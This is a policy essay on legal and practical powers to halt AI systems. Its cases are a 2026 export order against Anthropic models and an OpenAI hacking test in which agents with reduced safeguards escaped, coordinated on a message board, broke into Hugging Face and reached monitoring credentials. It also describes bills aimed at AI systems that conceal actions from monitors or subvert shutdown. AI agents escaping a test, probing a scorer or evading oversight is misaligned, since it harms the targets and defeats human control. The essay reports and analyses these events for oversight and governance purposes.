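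Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. If it had none, the shutdown removed very little danger, because anyone could have got the same help from a model that was still online.

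That is easier to see now than it was on the Friday. Officials had a warning from a company that had invested in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and a flaw in a model's safeguards that looks minor can turn out to be serious. A short pause while someone checked the warning would have been easy to defend, but the order lasted more than two weeks.

### Who decided that the models could return

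Commerce also made the first decision to ease the block. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The letter exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense because the government knew who would be using it.

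Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the idea that weaknesses in the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

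Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing. It is unclear whether Commerce made any of this a condition of lifting the controls.

The models returned in stages, in what Perez describes as a structured reopening conditioned on evidence. But nobody published a list of conditions like the FAA's for the 737 MAX, so another AI developer in Anthropic's position would have to work out from a company blog post what had satisfied Commerce.

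### How export law can reach access to a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can send an individual company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but has never sent one this broad.

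Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This is how an export order could apply to a foreign engineer in Anthropic's own office.

The harder problem is whether someone who types a question into Fable has received an export at all. Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might be controlling:

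- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only some of its foreign staff, possibly including researchers needed to fix the fault.
- **The answers.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon. This would support a limit on certain answers more easily than a ban on all use.
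- **Access to the running model.** This is what Commerce seems to have restricted, and it has the weakest legal basis. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing before anyone outside could read the order. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. (Perez still describes the legal basis as unstated, but the published letter cites two provisions.)

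One of the two provisions concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered foreign nationals from all countries, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, which seems to fit the case better.

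The essay then examines the claim that access is a "release" of technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. The Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as a release. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

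Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But if selling a program doesn't count as a release just because buyers could reverse-engineer it, giving users access to a model probably doesn't count as one just because they could distill it. The essay is more convincing than Commerce on this point, at least for ordinary users.

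A court may never decide whether the order was lawful. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the general statute that companies use to challenge federal agencies, so challengers are mostly limited to constitutional claims and the argument that Commerce exceeded its powers.

### Other powers the government could borrow

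In a 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, examined whether the US government could use existing laws to license AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models. It concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation, although existing laws could support parts of one.

The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Commerce had therefore given up its most direct legal means of controlling a model about a year before the June 2026 order.

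| Law | What it lets the government do | Main difficulty in stopping a model |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Require a licence to transfer technology abroad or to foreign nationals | Using a hosted model may not transfer any technology |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after the president declares an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad, and "informational materials" are exempt |
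| Defense Production Act | Put defence orders first, allocate materials and services, and demand information from industry | Congress wrote it to get things produced |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, is broader than export law in one useful way, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But it bars the president from restricting informational materials, and a model's written answers arguably qualify. Harvard Law Review also considers an earlier emergency order on foreign threats to American communications technology, but finds it a poor match because it was designed for imports. The Act would be hard to apply to a fault in an American company's model that endangered only Americans.

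The Defense Production Act does not require a foreign connection. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report their safety tests, a requirement that President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. An official might try to move computing capacity away from a dangerous model by using the Act's power to allocate services. That would be a novel use, and the Act restricts government control over a material's general distribution in the civilian market unless the material is scarce and essential to defence. Congress also has to keep renewing most of the Act. During an incident, the Act would probably be more useful for getting information from a developer or making a supplier prioritise emergency repairs.

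### What Executive Order 14,409 authorises

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, ten days before the letter, but the power Commerce used did not come from that order. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.

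Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The order gives none of the officials it names the power to halt a model, and it mentions the Commerce Secretary only as someone to consult.

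Section 5 of the executive order preserves departments' existing authority, so Commerce could use export law against Anthropic without formally contradicting the promise of a voluntary system. Officials nonetheless connected the two, telling Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, even though the system was supposed to be voluntary.

The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the 30-day review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Various officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. That may bring in more expertise, but it makes it harder to know who could say no, or whom a developer should call outside office hours.

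### How the government came to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. According to Quartz (2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release so that the government could test the model's security. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 partners instead of the public.

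Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described the process more mildly, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval.

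OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July and the model came out the next day.

Seeing what happened to Anthropic was probably one reason OpenAI agreed, but Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable order. The request also disrupted OpenAI much less, delaying a launch by 13 days, whereas Anthropic had to cut off existing users.

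### Is borrowing a power better than having none?

The best argument for what Commerce did is speed. Amazon raised the alarm on Thursday evening and Fable was offline by Friday night, whereas the EU's ordinary procedure can take more than five weeks. Congress has also never passed a law designed for such cases that Commerce could have used instead. If persuasion had failed, as officials said it had, the alternative was to leave online a model that they believed could help attackers.

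The law firm partner Dilyn Loveless writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, so they naturally extend to a model with military uses. Some of the order's critics accept that the government needs such a power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the supposed bypass was not a bypass, but that the White House must be able to demand a takedown for good reason and deserves some deference in an emergency. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent statutory process.

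It is justifiable to withhold a method of getting round safeguards for a few days, since publishing it invites people to try it. But that risk is no reason to withhold the legal grounds for the order, or the test that a developer must pass to get its model back online.

R Street objects that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers. This objection is good for models that anyone can download but weak here, because Anthropic's servers were the chokepoint and the order worked within hours. The law was still a poor fit. It is about foreigners, but its use cut off Americans and could have locked out the staff who had to repair the safeguards.

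Political misuse is the most serious worry. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the company was fighting the designation in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, although an official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but the government has no good way to show otherwise because it kept its reasons secret.

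In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order and the GPT-5.6 request together amount to licensing. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries that an unwritten system could let a president, for example, secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company's model while a competitor releases its own.

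By October the administration had still not published the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The criticism also comes from outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the arrangement a de facto preapproval regime. That seems about right for the most capable models. An administration official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first, and OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch. There is little sign of such a requirement for less capable models, but without a published threshold, a developer can't be sure whether its next model would be subject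 to it.

Conner wants Congress to replace all this with a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Under that power, Commerce could have shut Fable down just as fast on 12 June, but it would have had to defend the order to a judge while the models were still offline. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, is one early attempt to create such a power.

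## Where a stop takes effect: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Commerce's order against Anthropic worked within hours because the company could cut off every user of both models itself. A power to stop an AI system has little effect unless it reaches whoever can shut the system down, and with an agent that often means several firms.

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that runs it. In Perez's example of an email, the model only produces a request to send it, and the program that holds the email account sends it. Someone trying to stop an agent can therefore use conventional measures, such as closing the account, cancelling the password or cutting the connection, which work on the program whatever the model produces.

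### Six points at which someone can halt an agent

| Point | Who usually controls it | What a stop there achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | No new instructions | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program can't use that tool | The program, which may retry or find another route |
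| The program's server | Deployer or cloud company | The program stops there | The model, for everyone else who uses it; someone can also restart the program elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program, with actions already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Less computing power for the model | Chips already in use, because export controls cover buying them, not running them |
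| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment goes off | Everything the agent has done elsewhere; the logs may also be damaged |

The list comes from Perez. The model and its servers overlap because the same firm usually controls both, but the firm could either refuse requests from one customer or take down its servers and cut off everyone.

Stopping an agent at any of these points does not undo the messages it has sent, the payments it has made or the records it has changed. Perez also finds that no AI law in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the processors or the power supply, and that none provides for a halt at several points at once.

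The processors are the least practical place to stop an AI system today. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. That could help when nobody notices a problem, but somebody would still have to decide when to refuse a renewal and on what evidence.

### Stopping the ambulance agent without stopping the ambulances

Suppose the ambulance agent also texts low-priority callers that a nurse will ring them back. At 04:15 the night supervisor decides to take the agent out of use. By then it has ranked about 38 calls since it went wrong at 02:00, based on the service's average of 400 calls a day.

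The quickest way to stop the agent is to cut its connections, which the ambulance service controls. The service can protect new callers by withdrawing the agent's permission to change the queue and send texts. But the program is still running on the host's server, and people still have the texts it already sent, so someone with chest pain may be at home waiting for a nurse.

The agent firm can stop the program for all its customers. It should save the logs first. It should also cancel any scheduled work, because texts already queued with a phone company may otherwise still go out. The model firm can refuse the agent firm's requests, but the result would depend on how the agent firm wrote its program. A badly designed program might respond by giving every new call the same priority.

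A stop by the host is riskier. If the call log is on the same account as the agent, staff lose the list of calls they need to review when the host suspends the account.

When the agent is disconnected, the phone lines, call records, map and link to ambulance crews all have to keep working, and staff need a way to rank calls themselves. Some dependencies are easy to miss. For example, if the agent also puts new calls on the dispatchers' screens, they will see an empty queue once it is disconnected. The service would do better to discover this in a drill than during a real incident.

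### When anyone can download the model

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall every copy, so it gives up control over the model and the servers that run it. Even California's SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down a modified version only if they controlled it.

A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model's download page. This prevents new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies. Perez found no AI law addressed to the sites that distribute models.

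Someone can often still stop a particular copy of a downloaded model. If the agent firm runs the model on its own servers, it can stop both the model and the program without contacting another company, and a regulator would know whom to order. Stopping a copy is harder when nobody can identify the user or the user refuses to cooperate. If that user rents computing power, the only practical way to stop the copy may be through the cloud company.

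Running a model locally also protects its users when someone else imposes a stop. An ambulance agent built on downloaded weights would have kept working through the June shutdown of Fable. Hugging Face benefited similarly when it investigated the July intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked its requests to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers.

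### The July 2026 incident

The intrusion began with an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant the agents to work separately in a closed environment. The evaluation group METR later worked with Redwood Research to study the agents' messages and reasoning. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

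Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The companies' accounts give this sequence:

- **Late May.** An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
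- **Saturday 27 June.** A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop.
- **Sunday 5 July.** After agents overload an internal service, OpenAI opens a security incident, takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials.
- **Tuesday 7 July.** OpenAI resumes the tests. By the next day, agents are online and communicating again.
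- **Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and spread through them.
- **Thursday 16 July.** Hugging Face announces that it has dealt with an intrusion by an AI agent system and has reported it to law enforcement. It doesn't know which model was behind it.
- **Friday 17 July.** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.
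- **Sunday 19 July.** An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to begin stopping the tests.
- **Monday 20 July.** OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face.
- **Tuesday 21 July.** OpenAI tells the public.

### Who stopped the intrusion

Hugging Face stopped the activity at the system under attack, a point that is not on Perez's list. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It could do this without anyone's permission and without knowing who owned the agents. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its involvement, it credited Hugging Face's security team with stopping the activity.

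Some of the decline may have had another cause. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July, while the attack was still under way, but could not establish why. There may therefore have been fewer agents left by the time Hugging Face ended their access.

Hugging Face's stop also left agents running at OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July they turned to OpenAI's research systems and eventually gained administrator control of a cluster of computers. A stop at the target protects only that target, and the agents remain free to try somewhere else.

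OpenAI could reach the rest, but it took a while to find everything, even though it controlled the model, the program and their servers. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, ten days after the first stop, it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had found still running with little traffic. This delay makes Perez's complaint that the EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running seem more practical.

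### Earlier chances to stop the agents

The on-call staff had the best early chance to intervene on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. They had traced an alert to the right test and knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but they judged that the test could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain who could have overruled that advice.

One OpenAI team saw the agents' unauthorised internet access in May, and a different team handled the outage in July. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't grasp the significance of the message board. They treated the outage as a security fault, fixed the known weaknesses and let the tests resume two days later. It seems nobody had to show that the agents would behave differently. The FAA set much stricter conditions on who could approve the 737 MAX's return to service and on what evidence.

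Even on 19 July the response took hours. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, about 5 a.m. on Sunday in San Francisco, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents greatly expanded their access to OpenAI's systems. By then they could read, among other things, credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Much of this happened at weekends. The June alert came on a Saturday, the July outage spread over a holiday weekend, and the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems mostly on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

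The agents' own judgement did not reliably stop them either. Some declined to take part because they recognised that the attack was wrong. One paused for the same reason, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. It treated the message as permission, although the other agent had no more authority than it did.

OpenAI has changed its procedures since the incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) promises clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI's response also includes the 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts, and the company is building a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer.

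OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation after the event, having used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. Someone did receive an alert in June, but a page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

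Nearly all the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. METR's researchers had unusually good access to the agents' records, but OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were outside the scope of their review. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

### Could a public body have stopped the agents?

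Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement, and OpenAI later reported it to the EU's AI Office. Police can investigate a computer crime, but on 16 July nobody, including OpenAI, could have told them whose agents to stop. For the same reason, a minister with the power to shut down any AI system in the country would not have known where to send the order.

OpenAI was already stopping the tests when it made the connection. An order to stop them would have helped most between 27 June and 19 July, when only people at OpenAI had the relevant facts and they had not yet connected them.

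The legal powers were thin as well. No American AI law lets an official halt a running system, as Perez found, and the Commission's power to withdraw a model does not reach one that is still inside the company. Several developers had promised to show American authorities their models before release, but DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that this arrangement would not stop a product in testing. (Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement.)

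A public power could still have been useful after 20 July. An official could have required proof that every copy of the research model was off, which might have revealed the last one sooner. The official could also have decided when hacking tests could resume, but OpenAI made these decisions itself.

### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's position

State attorneys general became involved after the agents had stopped. Fifteen states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their statement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, while OpenAI says it was internally testing a model it never meant to release. The difference matters because many legal powers begin when a product reaches the market.

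California also had a binding agreement with OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta signed when the company restructured in 2025 and which included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta had opened an investigation by early September.

In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Hugging Face had ended the intrusion long before, so the lawsuit could not stop the attack, but it is a way to hold OpenAI accountable and perhaps to change how the company runs future tests.

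OpenAI accepts much of the factual criticism. In its August statement, the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said it "should never have occurred". It maintains that the agents' actions were unintended, that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and that customers' data was unaffected. It also argues that it must test models with fewer safeguards to find out what they can do.

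OpenAI's response to the early warnings is probably the hardest part of its conduct to defend. The technical report it published on 26 August concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the statement published with it says "should have". The difference may matter to a court deciding whether the harm was foreseeable. In OpenAI's favour, it responded to the July outage and fixed the weaknesses it had found before restarting, and the agents then used different ones.

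Companies may disclose less about incidents if their disclosures are used against them in lawsuits. OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistakes, although Fortune (2026) noted that it was under significant pressure to do so. METR's researchers worried that their investigation might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. If companies do become more secretive, a legal duty to preserve and hand over the records would become more important.

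### Getting several firms to act together

A phone call between OpenAI and Hugging Face on 13 July might have done more than any order. When the companies compared findings a week later, each had part of the answer. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If every large developer had a staffed contact for such questions, Hugging Face could have asked each of them to search its records for connections to the affected systems. The developers would not have been required to answer, though, and a company that suspects its own agents may want to talk to its lawyers first.

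Voluntary coordination has partly worked before. The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008. Infected computers looked for new instructions at web addresses that changed every day, so defenders had to block the addresses before the worm's makers could use them. Antivirus companies, service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a working group to do this. The group largely cut the makers off from the infected computers, but millions stayed infected.

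Perez quotes a participant who recalled that the group depended on volunteers and could not compel them, because anyone pressured would have left. Its members had a common enemy, but when the dangerous agent is one member's own product, that firm has more to lose from cooperating, and its competitors may be slow to help.

Coordination also needs an agreed starting point. About eleven months before OpenAI's June alert, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Their study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommended well-defined escalation procedures, regular exercises and closer coordination between companies and governments. OpenAI is now writing such thresholds. If staff had had one in June for agents that communicate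 without permission, they might have stopped the test without first judging how serious the behaviour was.

Somani and colleagues also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. OpenAI's agents didn't get that far, since staff could still shut them down. But the agents had reached the monitoring tool's credentials, which is a good reason to keep the means of stopping an agent on systems it can't access.

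For an agent built by several firms, Perez proposes an interruption plan that binds all of them before anyone puts the agent into use. The ambulance service's plan could fit on two pages. It would need to list a night-time phone number for each firm, the order in which the firms act, who confirms that the agent has stopped, and who may approve a restart. The firms also need a way to verify callers, because otherwise a stranger could attack the ambulance service by asking the model company to cut it off.

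The firms can't write a plan for every possible failure. Capability-based planning, a method from defence and disaster management, starts with the abilities that would be useful across many different emergencies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha et al., 2026) applies the method to AI. For the ambulance service, one such ability is having staff rank every call by hand through a Saturday night. The service would need that ability whether the agent had failed, the host had lost power or an official in Washington had taken the model offline.

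## Emergency shutdown powers written for AI

An emergency shutdown power lets a public authority order a company to stop a running AI system because harm is imminent or an incident has already occurred. The official who took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 had to use an export law, but South Korea and Vietnam already have shutdown powers written for AI, and legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed some.

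Korea's power is in Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, and Vietnam's is in Articles 12 and 35 of its AI law. The American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), and the British one is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was a forerunner of both proposals.

| | South Korea | Vietnam | US bill | UK amendment | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
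|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Head of any central government agency | Competent state authority | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State | The developer |
| Trigger | Urgent danger to life or body | A serious incident or, for older systems, a risk of serious damage | A "covered incident" has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI is contributing to a catastrophic risk | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan |
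| Who must obey | Developers, users and service providers | Those responsible for the system | Large commercial AI companies | Data centre operators and large AI providers | Nobody; developers and computing clusters need only the capability |
| Strongest measure | Emergency shutdown | Withdrawal or, for older systems, an end to operation | Full shutdown | Shutdown of a system or data centre | Full shutdown |
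| Special review | None | None | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | Report to Parliament; limited access to the High Court | None |
| Maximum duration | None | None | None | None | None |
| Conditions for restarting | None | None, but the authority may require a reassessment | None | An incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence | None |

### The powers in force in South Korea and Vietnam

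Korea's law has been in force since December 2020. Under Article 60, the head of a central government agency may request what Perez translates as an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The request can go to anyone who develops or uses the technology or provides a service with it. Recipients must comply unless they have a good reason not to.

If the ambulance service were Korean, the health minister could send this request to the service, the agent firm and the model firm at once, without finding that any of them had broken the law. The article doesn't define "good reason". A firm that expected more patients to die if it disconnected the agent would presumably have one, but it would have to make that judgement during the emergency and defend it later. The power covers only physical danger, so it would not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion.

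Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law requires developers and providers to urgently fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authority when a serious incident occurs. The authority may then require them to suspend, withdraw or reassess the system.

Article 35 covers systems that were already running when the law took effect on 1 March 2026. Their operators have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. The systems may keep running in the meantime, but the authority can suspend or terminate one if it finds a risk of serious damage. The EU's AI Act lacks a clear rule on this point, so a regulator's power over an older ambulance agent is uncertain there.

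### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down their customers' models.

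The bill would have required developers to set out in advance when they would shut a model down, and it would have let the state attorney general ask a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the law. It would not have let any official order a shutdown.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models may be just as dangerous. The ambulance agent illustrates his point, since a fairly small model could misrank emergency calls.

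### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The sponsors' copy of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a print date of 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the bill does not appear to have been a response to that disclosure.

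The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that contains such a system.
- It makes that technology available to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The current definitions would cover only the largest developers. The firm behind the ambulance agent's model might qualify, but the agent firm almost certainly would not.

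The Secretary would issue orders through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. One of four kinds of "covered incident" must have occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
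- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

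The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million apply only to unintended conduct. The Secretary could therefore act on a loss of control before anyone is hurt, which is sensible if a model has just obtained its own weights. But the definition of loss of control is so broad that, read literally, it could include a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (simulated attacks in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The Secretary could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet, and OpenAI could reply that the test was still structured. A better exclusion would cover only events that stay inside the test environment.

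#### What the Secretary could order

Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to take four kinds of measure:

1. stop the model from producing outputs
2. end users' access to it
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
4. shut the technology down

An order may include any of these, as long as it is proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The third could cut off one dangerous customer without interrupting service for everyone else. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider less drastic measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving an operation that depends on the model, such as an ambulance service, to a backup or an earlier version to avoid a sudden shutdown.

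A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance, for example through an inspection. Such a check would have been useful in July, when OpenAI found one last version of its research model still running ten days after it began stopping the tests.

#### How a company could challenge an order

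Suppose the Secretary issues an order at 06:00 on a Saturday.

- **Monday, 06:00.** The company's time to ask the Secretary to reconsider runs out. A request does not suspend the order.
- **The following Saturday, 06:00.** If the company asked at the last minute, the Secretary's five days to decide end here. Silence counts as a refusal.
- **Day 60.** The company's time to petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit runs out.

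The bill does not appear to stop the company from going to court on the first day, but it sets no deadline for the court's decision, no maximum length for the order and no test for restarting. It also gives customers no right to use these procedures, even if the order has disabled a service they depend on.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company just above the revenue threshold, but one with annual revenue above about $7.3 billion takes in more than that every day. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

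A less obvious weakness is that the bill forgives a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could argue that this exception applied.

PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as in committee in late August, and there is no sign that it has advanced since. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

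### The UK amendment

The Labour MP Alex Sobel first tabled the British proposal in the House of Commons as New Clause 12. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other sponsors, including two Conservatives. The Commons debated the clause on 16 June but did not add it to the bill. In August Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a revised version in the House of Lords.

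His version is in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of proposed amendments. It would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- there is a security or operational compromise in a relevant computer system
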